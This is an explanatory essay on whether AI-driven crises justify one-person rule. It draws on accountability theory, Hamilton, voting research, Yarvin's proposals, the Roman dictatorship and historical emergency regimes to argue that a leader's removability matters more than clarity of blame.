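# AI and the Appeal of One-Person Rule: Crisis Leadership, the Record of Strongmen and the Risk of Democratic Backsliding

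## What one-person rule, accountability and backsliding mean

One-person rule is government in which a single leader can overrule the party, army, courts and parliament that would otherwise share in decisions. Kings and emperors ruled this way by right. In modern states, people tend to propose it as a remedy for an emergency, and those who favour it can now point to the rapid progress of artificial intelligence (AI) as a new kind of emergency. Political scientists have studied personal rule for decades, mostly in dictatorships and more recently in democracies. Writers on AI risk worry that AI could let one person, or a few, run a state without the many helpers rulers have always needed.

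Suppose an AI system finds a way to forge the digital signatures banks rely on, and payments across a country stop over a weekend. Parliament is in recess. When it returns, three committees claim jurisdiction, and the bill that would let the government shut down the affected networks is two weeks from a vote. A senior minister proposes putting one named coordinator in charge. The coordinator may give orders to ministries, banks and AI companies until payments work again, and will answer for the outcome. Many sensible people would agree. Whether they have agreed to a crisis manager or a ruler depends on terms the minister has not mentioned, above all who can end the arrangement if the coordinator wants it to continue.

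### Why AI counts as a technology shock

A technology shock is a change in technology fast enough to upset jobs, security or institutions before they can adapt. AI in late 2026 fits that description. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading AI developers, announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and newer standards do not share the flaws, but both have moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. The development of AI is also speeding up. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's recent progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited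 AI assistance with most of the gain. That estimate is uncertain, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, though even the lowest figure is an acceleration.

### Strong leaders and strongmen

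Power concentration means that one person or a small group gains control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in saying that an actor has power if it can get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. By that definition, the coordinator concentrates power from the first hour, which is not in itself cause for alarm. They reserve the word "extreme" for cases in which AI lets a few actors severely disempower most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result.

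A strongman is a ruler, elected or not, whose personal authority outweighs that of party, army, courts and parliament. A strong constitutional executive can look much the same until other people try to stop them. A British prime minister with a large majority can pass nearly any law. Boris Johnson won such a majority in 2019, but his own party forced him out less than three years later. A leader's formal powers are therefore a poor guide to which kind of leader a country has.

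One sign of one-person rule under an elected leader is the leader's hold on the ruling party. *Personalist ruling parties in democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2021) calls a party personalist to the extent that it serves the leader's career and the leader controls it more than its other senior figures do. In a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies’ Latest Threat* (2026), Frantz says a simple sign of such a party is that the leader founded it. In her account, most voters have no time to study whether a new law on judges is harmful, so they take their cue from politicians they already trust. If those politicians owe everything to the leader, nobody on the leader's side warns them.

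Frantz also separates personalism from populism, which scholars sometimes treat as a strategy and sometimes as an ideology. She describes Macky Sall, the former president of Senegal, as close to an anti-populist, yet he fully controlled his party and tried to dismantle limits on his office.

### Personal rule, party rule and military rule

Political scientists use "personalist regime" more narrowly than "strongman rule". The term covers only autocracies, so it excludes the rule of an elected strongman in a working democracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, apply it where one man, soldier or civilian, has discretion over both policy and appointments. In a dominant-party regime, the party controls both and can at times restrain the leader. In a military regime, as they use the term, an officer rules but other officers can restrain him.

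A dictator's military background therefore reveals little about the kind of regime he leads. Another well-known data set classes a dictatorship as military if the dictator has ever worn a military uniform. Geddes and colleagues instead ask who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had fellow officers jailed or killed. They class a general as personalist if the other generals can no longer constrain him. Their method requires more judgement, which they accept because they want to know what happens inside the ruler's inner circle.

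They also stop counting a government as a democracy, even if it was freely elected, once it changes the formal or informal rules to limit competition at later elections. They date the start of the autocracy from that act, such as the arrest of opposition politicians.

Even a strongman depends on a ruling coalition, the people whose active support he needs to stay in office, such as commanders, police chiefs and party leaders. According to Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, when Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, his coalition consisted of his father's old comrades-in-arms, business elites and Baath Party officials. Svolik classifies autocracies by how much power a ruler's allies still have over him. In a contested autocracy they can threaten to overthrow him, which keeps him roughly to his bargain with them. An established autocrat has gathered so much power that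 this threat is no longer credible. Stalin is the standard example of a leader who began as first among equals and, after his purges, was an established autocrat.

Svolik thinks this path is rare, since the allies have strong reasons to block it. But they have no court to appeal to, they may be killed if a rebellion fails, and they are seldom sure that one would succeed. So they let the first small power grab pass, and perhaps the second, and each one leaves them less able to resist the next. The coordinator's colleagues would face a milder version of this problem every time the mandate grew a little. Stead and Hobbs also worry that loyal AI systems might one day do the coalition's work.

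### Being visible and being removable

The minister promised that the coordinator would "answer for" the outcome. Accountability is a duty to explain one's decisions to others who can punish or remove the decision-maker. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes an actor and a forum, which might be a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must tell the forum what he did and, where things went wrong, justify it. The forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may then face consequences.

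Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Other scholars treat reporting and debate as enough. The consequences Bovens has in mind can be modest. An ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone but may still obtain redress, and a bad television appearance can itself be a penalty.

The minister's promise offers little of what this list requires. A coordinator who gives a televised briefing every evening is highly visible, and the whole country knows whom to blame. But Bovens does not count a monologue to the general public as account-giving. He considers transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Dictatorships often have this kind of visibility too, since everyone knows who is in charge. The argument for a single leader relies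 on blame being easy to assign, but blame does little if the people who assign it cannot act on it.

The mild consequences on Bovens's list may not be enough for someone who commands the police, so the test should be stricter than Bovens's: can some body remove this person against his will during the crisis? The timing matters because accountability, as Bovens describes it, requires the actor to account for conduct after the fact. If a coordinator will answer for the outcome "when it is over", and also decides when it is over, he may never have to answer for it.

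### Coups and backsliding

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state or its armed forces. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, use a narrower definition to count them. They include only open, illegal attempts by members of the military or state elite to unseat the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. Violence is not required. Legal pressure does not count, so a Thai general's public advice to his prime minister to step down in 2008 was not a coup attempt.

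Their version leaves out leaders who overthrow their own constitutions, and they struck 52 such "self-coups" from their list of candidate cases. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls these executive coups, in which an elected chief executive suspends the constitution and takes power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. These cases belong in a study of one-person rule because the person most likely to seize extra power in a crisis may already hold office.

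Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press and other checks by an elected government. Bermeo uses the term more broadly to include coups, but many later writers reserve it for the gradual kind, which usefully distinguishes it from a coup. The form most relevant to a crisis leader is what Bermeo named executive aggrandisement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on the office one at a time, usually through a vote or a lawful decree, so that each change can be presented as the will of the people.

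Turkey is Bermeo's main example. In 2010 voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. None of this involved military force, and opponents could not have pointed to a single day when democracy ended. Bermeo found that this gradual method was becoming more common as sudden takeovers became rarer. She counted five executive coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

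If the coordinator in the payments crisis sent soldiers to arrest the cabinet, that would be a coup. It would be backsliding if parliament, perhaps with a decent reason each time, voted to extend the mandate by six months, then to exempt the coordinator's orders from judicial review, then to put off an election because the voting rolls might not be secure.

### Four hard cases

A wartime prime minister may censor newspapers, direct industry and postpone elections and still be a constitutional leader, as long as parliament can replace them. Winston Churchill held such powers for five years and left office in July 1945 because he lost an election.

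A popular president who ignores court rulings is a strongman, even if he was fairly elected. His popularity suggests he would win the next election, but it doesn't show who could stop him before then. His conduct is hard to classify. Defying a court is illegal, so it falls outside executive aggrandisement, which uses lawful methods, but he has not suspended the constitution either. El Salvador's Nayib Bukele sent soldiers into the legislature and obtained the right to run again, all with very high approval. Frantz, who discussed him with Democracy Paradox, considers democracy there to be gone.

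The head of a ruling party with term limits can be an autocrat without being a strongman. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party governed for most of the twentieth century through presidents who each served one term and then gave way to the party's next choice. A country's classification can become outdated, though. Svolik used China as his example of regular, institutionalised changes of leader, but Frantz now sees solid evidence that rule there has become more personal under Xi Jinping.

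The head of a company whose AI the state depends on fits the definitions worst. He holds no public office and has seized nothing, so he is not a strongman and there has been no coup, but power has still become concentrated. His board and its shareholders can remove him, and voters control neither. Stead and Hobbs list dependence on AI among the ways in which concentrated power could become permanent. They call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, over limits on the military's use of the company's models, a warning shot. The cryptography findings show a friendlier form of the same dependence. The government learned of the weaknesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, and consulted with them on what to disclose and when.

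### Two claims

The minister's proposal rests on the claim that one leader suits such times, because somebody has to decide quickly and the public should know who decided. The opposing claim is that strongman regimes tend to fail, which can mean that the leader falls, that the regime falls with him, or that he stays for decades and governs badly. Across the 280 autocratic regimes that Geddes and colleagues catalogued between 1946 and 2010, the regime survived the dictator's fall about half the time, but personal regimes usually fell with their leader. Personal rule can still last a long time. Military regimes broke down at a high yearly rate compared with other autocracies, while Fidel Castro, whom Svolik counts among the established autocrats, ruled Cuba for half a century. Both claims could be true if the leader who suits the first six months of a crisis is still in power twenty years later.

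## The argument that a single leader is easier to hold to account

Supporters of the coordinator in the payments crisis usually argue that delay does damage of its own, and that groups are slow because somebody has to win over each member. They add that when one person decides, the public knows whom to blame if things go wrong, and a leader who knows he will take the blame has a reason to do the job well. They conclude that one leader should be both more effective and more accountable than a committee.

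That conclusion goes further than it seems to. If the argument is right, a committee is both slower than a single leader and harder to hold to account, so a country does not have to choose between speed and accountability in an emergency. Most people think it does, and that emergency power means giving up some checks for a while in return for quick decisions.

The claim about speed is easier to accept, but it holds only when waiting would do more harm than a mistake. While payments are down, shops and workers lose money every day, but an order that shuts down the wrong network could prolong the outage. The claim about blame needs closer examination, and its best-known defence is more than two centuries old.

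### Hamilton's case for one executive

In *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788, Alexander Hamilton argued against the view, held by many Americans, that power was safer in several hands. Most states made their governors share power with a council, but the US Constitution, which New York had not yet ratified, put a single president at the head of the executive.

Hamilton argues that a good executive needs energy, which comes chiefly from unity. One man will show more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than any larger number. Even the Roman republic, he notes, had to turn to a temporary dictator when it was in danger. He warns that leaders of equal rank become rivals and draw the public into their disputes. People often oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it, and if they took part but lost the argument, they feel honour-bound to see it fail.

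Hamilton's weightier objection to a plural executive is that it "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". When a council makes a bad decision, each member can say that the others overruled him, and few outsiders will check. His example was New York, where the governor shared the power of appointment with a council and some of the appointments were scandalous. The governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public never learned whose influence had secured them. Without a clear target, public opinion no longer restrains officials, and voters lose the chance to discover misconduct in time to remove or punish the person responsible.

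He also disputes the idea that power is safer when several people share it. A council of six to twelve is small enough for an artful leader to unite, and once united it has more influence than any member would have alone. People watch a lone officer more closely and suspect him sooner.

Lawyers who favour a "unitary executive" in the United States still cite Federalist No. 70, but Hamilton's case for a single executive depends on being able to hold that person responsible. He made an exception for Britain, where the king reigned for life and the law treated him as unaccountable. Hamilton thought nothing could be wiser there than to give the king a council, whose members the nation could at least punish for their advice. In a republic, which can hold its chief magistrate personally responsible, he thought a council would only help the magistrate avoid blame. If a president became as hard to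 remove as a king, the same reasoning would favour giving him a council.

### Do voters punish more when they know who decided?

Hamilton's evidence came from Roman history and New York politics. Political scientists have since tried to measure the effect with election results. They study economic voting, the habit of rewarding or punishing a government for the state of the economy, and "clarity of responsibility", meaning how easily voters can tell which parties made the policy.

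Earlier comparisons across countries had found only weak and inconsistent economic voting. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, thought the politics of each country might explain why, and analysed 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies. Voters held governing parties responsible for the economy where clarity of responsibility was high but not where it was low, according to the summary by Royed, Leyden and Borrelli (2000) in *Is ‘Clarity of Responsibility’ Important for Economic Voting?*. Powell and Whitten's index of clarity uses five features of a political system: party discipline, whether the opposition chairs committees, the opposition's strength in the second chamber, how often the country has minority governments, and how often it has coalitions. Britain and New Zealand rank as high-clarity countries, Italy and the Netherlands as low.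 Clarity may also affect whether people vote. *Who is responsible?* found lower turnout where clarity was lower, across 396 elections in 34 democracies.

This gives Hamilton's argument shaky support. Two specialists, Duch and Stevenson, have called the evidence from national election results "fragile". *Economic Voting in Latin America* (2018), a study of presidential elections in 18 countries, found that the usual European idea of clarity fits that region poorly. This is a problem for the argument, because an elected president is closer to a single leader than anyone in a European cabinet.

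Other work suggests that voters can know whom to blame even when formal power is dispersed. Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci (2013), in *Clarity of responsibility*, used surveys from 27 European countries to separate the effect of formal rules that disperse power from the effect of the current government's cohesion. Having an identifiable and cohesive government mattered most, and the formal rules had no direct effect. A united cabinet can therefore give the public someone to blame while the courts and parliament keep all their powers, which weakens the case for removing checks in the name of accountability.

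Voters who know whom to blame also need an opposition they can turn to. *Divided We Fall* (2009) covers 145 elections in 17 parliamentary democracies between 1965 and 1997, and counts effective opposition parties by giving large ones more weight. In the countries with clear responsibility, unemployment reliably lost the government votes only when the opposition was fairly united, with up to about two and a half effective parties. Ireland in 1987 had 16.8% unemployment, clear responsibility and about 1.4 effective opposition parties. The study estimates that unemployment accounted for 9.4 of the 15.1 percentage points of the vote that the government lost. With more than 3.2 effective opposition parties, the estimated effect would no longer have been statistically distinguishable from zero. A strongman who splits or jails his opponents can therefore make it much harder for voters to punish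 him, even when they know he is responsible.

Voters also don't assign blame neutrally. In survey experiments, Tilley and Hobolt (2011) found that party loyalty has pervasive effects on whom people hold responsible. Tromborg (2022), in *Can responsibility attributions be sensible in the presence of partisan‐motivated reasoning?*, is more hopeful. He found the same bias among nearly 3,800 people surveyed in Denmark and Britain, but independents and the government's own supporters still held governing parties more responsible for the economy than opposition parties, even when they thought it was doing badly. However, British opposition supporters who thought the economy had become much better gave their own party more of the credit than the party in power.

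All this research has a large gap as evidence about strong leaders. The countries studied differed a good deal in how clearly voters could tell who was responsible, but citizens could vote the government out in every one of them. Comparing Britain with Belgium therefore cannot show how much it helps to know whom to blame when a leader can postpone the election.

### A small model of blame and removal

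A toy model helps to keep blame and removal apart. It is purely an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a leader can abuse his office for a gain of r. Staying in office is worth V to him, which he discounts by a factor δ because it lies in the future. If he behaves, he keeps the office and its value, δV. If he abuses it, he gets r now, but there is a chance a that the public blames the right person and a chance s that it can then remove him. He therefore loses δV with probability a × s, and his expected payoff is r + (1 − a × s) × δV. Behaving pays at least as well when

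a × s × δV ≥ r

Let δV be 9 and r be 4.

| Arrangement | Blame lands (a) | Removal follows (s) | a × s × δV | Does he behave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural executive | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.05 | Yes, just |
| Single leader, removable | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | Yes, easily |
| Single leader, entrenched | 1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | No |

Replacing the council with a removable leader doubles the deterrent, which is Hamilton's point. But if the leader's chance of removal then falls by half, to 0.45, the deterrent is no stronger than it was under the council. Slightly below that, he abuses his office even though everyone knows he is to blame.

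The model assumes that a well-behaved council member is never blamed for a colleague's misconduct, which favours the council. If he is blamed one time in ten, good behaviour protects him less. The deterrent then drops to (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.9 × 9, or 3.24, and the council fails the test as well.

It favours the single leader far more, because it treats s as fixed. Leaders can commit abuses that lower s, such as packing the electoral commission. Suppose such an abuse cuts a leader's chance of removal from 0.9 to 0.3 before the public reacts. The deterrent he faces is then 2.7 instead of 8.1, so he goes ahead. An arrangement that easily stops him from stealing may not stop him from entrenching himself, after which he can steal too. Executive aggrandisement works in much this way.

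The idea that re-election gives politicians a reason to behave has a formal literature behind it, which began with Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*. The model closest to this one comes from Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. Each term, the incumbent sees how favourable conditions are, which Ferejohn calls θ, and then decides how hard to work. Voters see only the result, which is effort multiplied by conditions, so they cannot tell laziness from bad luck. They re-elect him if the result reaches some standard K. To reach it he must put in effort of K/θ, and he will do so only if

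cost of that effort ≤ δ × (value of being in office − value of being out)

Otherwise he does nothing and accepts defeat. If voters set the standard, K, too high, he gives up more often, and if they set it too low, he makes less effort than he could. For the simplest version of the model, Ferejohn concluded that voters should never change the standard and should set it at a level the incumbent meets in half of his terms.

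The algebra behind that result contained an error that went uncorrected for decades. Gieczewski and Li (2023) showed that Ferejohn had overlooked how a tough standard in later years makes office less worth keeping now. Even a slightly lower fixed standard would serve voters better than his. In the simple case, voters do best to start strict and become more lenient, so that the incumbent's chance of failing in a given term starts at 0.5 and falls towards about 0.32. Ferejohn's condition for effort still holds. Like the toy inequality, it requires the prospect of losing office to outweigh the benefit of misconduct or idleness.

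The big difference is that removal is automatic in Ferejohn's model. An incumbent whom voters reject always leaves office, so s is effectively 1 and strongmen do not arise. Even so, Ferejohn found two ways for voters to lose control. One is a shortage of rivals. Voters in the model ignore challengers' promises, because challengers could break them once in office, and their only leverage is that someone else is available to replace the incumbent. Ferejohn suggests that one-party states may protect their officeholders by controlling who can enter politics.

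The other is division among the voters. If each voter judges the incumbent by what she personally receives, he needs to satisfy only a bare majority. Voters outside that majority will accept less to join it, those inside must lower their demands to stay, and the bidding continues until nobody can demand anything. Ferejohn's remedy is for voters to judge the incumbent by how the whole country is doing. That is a lot to ask of voters in a polarised country, even when it is obvious who is in charge.

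### Yarvin's chief executive and his board

Curtis Yarvin, a technology entrepreneur who blogged for years as Mencius Moldbug, would abolish elections and give a board of directors the power to remove the leader. In *Patchwork*, Moldbug (2008) proposed replacing nations with many small city-states, each a company with a chief executive in full control. The US vice president, JD Vance, has referred to Yarvin when discussing a purge of the federal bureaucracy, according to Harvard Magazine's *Danielle Allen Debates Far-Right Blogger Curtis Yarvin*.

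In his popular argument, Yarvin asks people to look around the room at what companies have made. Marginal Revolution's *Democracy, Capitalism and Monarchy (Yarvin)* (2025), which calls much of his thinking superficial, quotes him telling the *New York Times* that companies "are actually little monarchies". He says one of them made your laptop, and invites his audience to imagine the laptop that a California Department of Computing would have produced. He adds that ships and aircraft have captains because somebody has to be in charge where safety is at stake.

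By his own account, the ruler would still face a check. In *Monarchism and fascism today*, a post on his newer blog, Gray Mirror, he writes of "an engineering tradeoff between autocracy and accountability". His model is a corporate board that meets four times a year and has no power except to replace the chief executive. Ideally, it goes decades without needing to do so.

Scott Alexander collects the details of the older design in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*. Shareholders own the state, and profit is the measure of good government. Yarvin chose profit because a board that could argue about what good government means would split into factions and return the country to parliamentary politics. He also saw that a ruler might refuse to leave office, so every weapon the state owns would need a code to fire, and the board would hold a key that overrides the ruler's. The directors might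 live abroad or stay anonymous so that the ruler could not round them up.

In the toy model, Yarvin wants a at 1 and s close to 1, without elections. He is more careful about removal than most people who call for a strong leader. When he was younger, Yarvin thought dictators who rise through a political party are gangsters, violent because some other gangster always wants the job, and he warned his readers against populist strongmen. Alexander complains that Yarvin has since dropped these safeguards in practice and backs a leader who has none of them. *Monarchism and fascism today* still includes the board. But in Gray Mirror's *Policies of the deep right*, Yarvin urges voters to elect a monarch through the presidency, which he says is completely legal. A monarch who took office that way would have no board above him unless somebody created one first.

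The comparison with companies has a more basic problem. Unlike a monarch, a company chief has legal duties to the company and answers to a board that can revoke his authority, as Muzainy Shahiefisally explains in Compact. Shareholders elect that board at annual meetings, so they vote more often than the citizens of any democracy. Shahiefisally thinks this resembles a parliamentary system, in which representatives choose a prime minister and can depose him. If so, Apple's success is evidence for strong leaders whom others can dismiss.

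He also points out that someone could buy enough shares to fill the board with loyalists and rewrite the state's constitution, including any right of residents to leave. Yarvin's followers rely on that right to discipline the ruler, since subjects who dislike one city-state are supposed to move to another.

Yarvin could accept much of this, since he wants a board too. Alexander's deeper objection is that a country, unlike a company, has no government above it to enforce its rules. If Apple's chief executive tried to keep the shareholders' money, the US government would stop him. Separation of powers exists to deal with the lack of an outside enforcer, and companies do well without it because they already have one. Yarvin's substitute for the courts and police is the locked weapons, so his whole design depends on a system that no country has ever relied on to remove a ruler.

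Boards can fail to hold a chief executive to account even when the law supports them. Nobody doubted the legal right of OpenAI's board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but it had to take him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The law can also become more lenient. Jackson, in *A Populist CEO in Corporate Law's Court?*, describes changes to Delaware's corporate law that make it easier for controlling shareholders, some of them technology chiefs, to make deals in their own interest without liability.

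Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, debated Yarvin there in May 2025. Yarvin argued that American government is already hardly democratic, since members of the House of Representatives who seek re-election win 98% of the time. Allen agreed that this is a significant problem, and she wants to end party primaries, which she thinks give parties power at the expense of the general public. But she saw no reason to respond with "unaccountable CEO monarchs", and said that autocracies throughout history have consistently violated freedom.

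The 98% re-election figure does not by itself show whether members of Congress are held to account. In the toy model, a well-deterred leader never loses office and an entrenched one seldom does, so their re-election records can look much alike. They can be told apart only by what happens when an incumbent does something seriously wrong.

Allen's disagreement with Yarvin is also about who should be able to remove the ruler. She comes from a family of activists who, she said, believed that people need power of their own to thrive. Yarvin's board answers to shareholders, so even if it worked perfectly, it would punish only what they count as abuse. In Alexander's account of the design, the directors would fire a ruler who tried to kill a minority if the market thought that was bad for business. People living under such a ruler have good reason to want a safeguard that does not depend on the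 share price.

Glen Weyl, a co-founder of the RadicalxChange Foundation, argued against one-person rule in Open to Debate's *Should the U.S. Be Ruled by a CEO Dictator?* (2025). He said that putting power under one leader undermines the core values of the American political system. Someone who cares only about results may not be persuaded by that, and would have to look at what strongmen have delivered.

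None of these replies refutes Hamilton. When one named person is in charge, it is clearer who is to blame, and that makes him more accountable as long as somebody else can still remove him. Once nobody can, knowing whom to blame does very little to hold him to account. In the payments crisis, the coordinator's post is therefore defensible if parliament can dismiss him on any day it chooses and he cannot stop it from meeting.

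### Mistakes that one person misses

Accountability gives a leader a reason to try, but he can still be wrong. A coordinator who fears dismissal may work twenty hours a day and still shut down the wrong network.

Hamilton wrote that differences of opinion in a legislature "often promote deliberation and circumspection", and that speed there does more harm than good. Once the legislature had decided, he thought, dissent only slowed the work. That is fair if the executive is carrying out somebody else's decision. But the minister's coordinator would be choosing which systems to switch off, often with poor information, and Hamilton wanted a legislature to take its time over that kind of judgement.

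A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows roughly how much a second opinion helps. Suppose the hospitals' payroll runs through one of the networks on the coordinator's list, and a competent engineer who reads the order has a 70% chance of noticing. One reader misses the problem 30% of the time, while three who work independently all miss it less than 3% of the time. But real advisers are never fully independent, and three of them may be little better than one if they trained in the same place or wait to hear what the boss thinks.

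The coordinator could get most of this benefit without sharing the decision. Hamilton objected mainly to councils whose consent the executive needs. He noted that New Jersey's governor could consult a council whose resolutions, as far as Hamilton could tell, did not bind him. The coordinator could likewise be required to hear objections before an order takes effect but remain free to overrule them. That might take an hour, while the bill in parliament would take two weeks. Hamilton would still worry that advisers give a leader someone to hide behind, but a written record of who objected would make that harder. This works only if the engineers are willing to tell the coordinator he is wrong, and they are less likely to do that if he can ruin them and nobody can remove him.

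## Emergency rule that was meant to end

The minister expects the coordinator to step down once payments work again. The Roman Republic also gave one person great power for one task and a short time. It did so for about three hundred years, mostly without trouble, but two generals later took the title of dictator without its limits. Most constitutions now include emergency powers of some kind, and governments have used them often enough for researchers to compare the results.

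### How the Romans appointed a dictator

The Roman Republic divided authority among elected magistrates, headed by two consuls who served for a year. They had no single chief above them, which was awkward in a war. The Romans' solution, according to Devereaux (2022) in *Collections*, was to appoint a dictator. The Senate, which could only advise, recommended the appointment, and one of the consuls made it. If the consuls disagreed, they drew lots for the right to choose. A consul could name anyone except himself, so one who wanted the post needed his colleague to name him. One consul, furious that the Senate wanted a dictator after he had bungled a campaign, picked his own former slave, who soon had to resign.

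Each Roman dictator received a stated task, usually to fight a war. Some only held elections, and one refilled the Senate after Hannibal's army had killed many of its members at Cannae in 216 BC. A dictator could direct the other magistrates within his task, but his authority did not necessarily extend beyond it. Manius Valerius, appointed to fight a war in 494 BC, won it and then urged the Senate to compromise with the discontented common people. When it refused, he told the senators that his powers did not cover internal disputes, and he resigned.

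A Roman dictator could not make laws on his own, though he could propose them to an assembly. The other magistrates stayed in office, as did the tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens and could block officials. Devereaux thinks the tribunes could have blocked a dictator who tried to seize power, but Voigt (2021) writes in *Contracting for Catastrophe* that they could not block a dictator's decisions. If Voigt is right, the Romans had no quick way to stop a bad decision and had to wait for the dictator to leave office.

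By the usual account, a Roman dictator left office when he had finished his task or after six months, whichever came first. The six months may not have been a firm rule. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Dictator* (2022), a review of Mark Wilson's history of the office, explains his view that early dictators instead set a custom of resigning as soon as the job was done. Some stayed longer than six months, but among 66 cases Wilson found only one dictator who tried to outstay his mandate.

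Devereaux counts roughly 85 of these dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, and in none of them did the dictator seize the state. His explanation is mostly practical. A dictator commanded a militia of voters for a few months, too little time to turn them against their own assemblies. If he had announced that he was staying, the other magistrates could have stopped cooperating. Leaving early also benefited him, since a reputation for public spirit mattered more to a Roman politician than a few extra weeks in command. In the toy model of blame and removal, the Romans kept the chance of removal high and also reduced the value of staying in office.

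### How Sulla and Caesar broke it

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictators for well over a century. Their wars were now far away, and they could usually deal with a crisis by sending another commander with a larger army. Some of these commands lasted for years, and the soldiers grew loyal to their generals.

In 82 BC one of those generals, Lucius Cornelius Sulla, captured Rome in a civil war. One consul was dead and the other had fled. By custom, the Senate could appoint a caretaker for five days to hold new elections, but Sulla made the caretaker propose a law naming Sulla dictator. The assembly passed it while his army was killing thousands of his opponents. The law let him legislate by himself, prevented the tribunes from blocking him and set no limit on his term. His task was to reform the constitution, which no earlier dictator had been asked to do.

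Sulla resigned after a few years. He seems to have thought of the office as his alone, but others could copy it, and Julius Caesar did from 49 BC. Caesar had his dictatorship renewed several times and became dictator for life in February 44 BC. A group of senators killed him the next month. Mark Antony then passed a law that set the death penalty for any Roman who accepted the office.

Devereaux writes of the dictatorship that "it is the guardrails, not the office, that matter", and by guardrails he means short commands and an elite willing to compromise. Sulla and Caesar both marched on Rome while holding more ordinary commands and took the title of dictator afterwards. By then many of Sulla's soldiers had served under him for more than five years, and Caesar had led his army in Gaul for eight. On Devereaux's view, the expiry date of the coordinator's mandate matters less than whether the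 police would stop taking his orders once it passed.

### Can law control an emergency ruler?

Niccolò Machiavelli, who revived interest in the Roman dictatorship in the sixteenth century, also defended it. In his *Discourses on Livy* he argued that power harms a republic when men seize it or hold it for too long, but seldom when the republic grants it by a regular procedure. Voigt quotes his warning that republics without a dictatorship or something like it "will always be ruined in grave incidents".

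His reasoning was partly about speed, but he also argued that a state with no lawful procedure for emergencies must either obey its laws and perish or break them to survive. Once people get used to seeing laws broken for good reasons, somebody will break them for bad ones. Machiavelli also knew that a lawful appointment was not enough to prevent tyranny. In 451 BC the Romans freely chose ten men to write a code of laws but suspended the consuls and tribunes at the same time, which left nobody to watch the ten, and they became tyrants.

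In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter drew on this tradition to set eleven conditions for emergency rule. Several democracies had recently won a war by partly suspending their normal government, and he thought they had been right to do so. Under his conditions, the person who will hold the power must not be the one who declares the emergency or the one who declares it over. The government must also arrange how emergency rule will end before it begins, make no permanent changes, and afterwards restore the old order as fully as it can. The minister's proposal meets the condition on who ends the emergency only if parliament, not the coordinator, decides when payments are working again.

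Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, would have thought such a list useless. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He argued that no law can describe in advance every danger to a state or what it will take to meet it, so somebody has to judge when the normal rules no longer apply. In an earlier book, Schmitt had distinguished dictators who suspend a constitution to rescue it from those who use their power to found a new order. Cincinnatus, who gave up the Roman dictatorship after fifteen days, belongs to the first type, while Sulla fits the second much better.

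Schmitt was right that somebody has to decide, but it need not be one person. The Romans split the decision between the Senate and a consul. Voigt gives modern examples at both extremes. In Kazakhstan the head of the executive can declare an emergency alone, while in Liberia both chambers of parliament must approve. He also doubts that constitutions fail to anticipate new dangers as badly as Schmitt supposed. The average constitution lasts less than twenty years, so most countries have had many chances to update their emergency rules. A follower of Schmitt could answer that when the president and parliament disagree in a real crisis, one of them will prevail and therefore be sovereign.

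Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, accept some of this but think Americans worry too much about tyranny. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they argue that legislatures and courts know too little and act too late to control a modern executive, and that in a crisis they tend to give it what it asks for. In their view, politics restrains the executive instead. A president has to face elections and needs public trust, so he may limit his own power to win it, for example by giving senior posts to members of the other party.

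Their description of crises is persuasive, but political restraints need some law to work. A leader who packs the electoral commission weakens both political and legal restraints.

### Weimar Germany, wartime Britain and India

Rossiter's questions about who starts and ends an emergency are a good way to compare real cases.

| Case | Who declared it? | Who renewed it? | Who could end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
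| Germany, Article 48 | The president | The president, by new decrees | Parliament, unless he dissolved it |
| Germany, Enabling Act | Parliament, under threat | A Nazi parliament, later Hitler | In practice, nobody but Hitler |
| Britain, 1940–45 | Parliament | Parliament | Parliament, and voters once it called an election |
| India, 1975–77 | The president, at the prime minister's request | Nobody had to | In practice, the prime minister |

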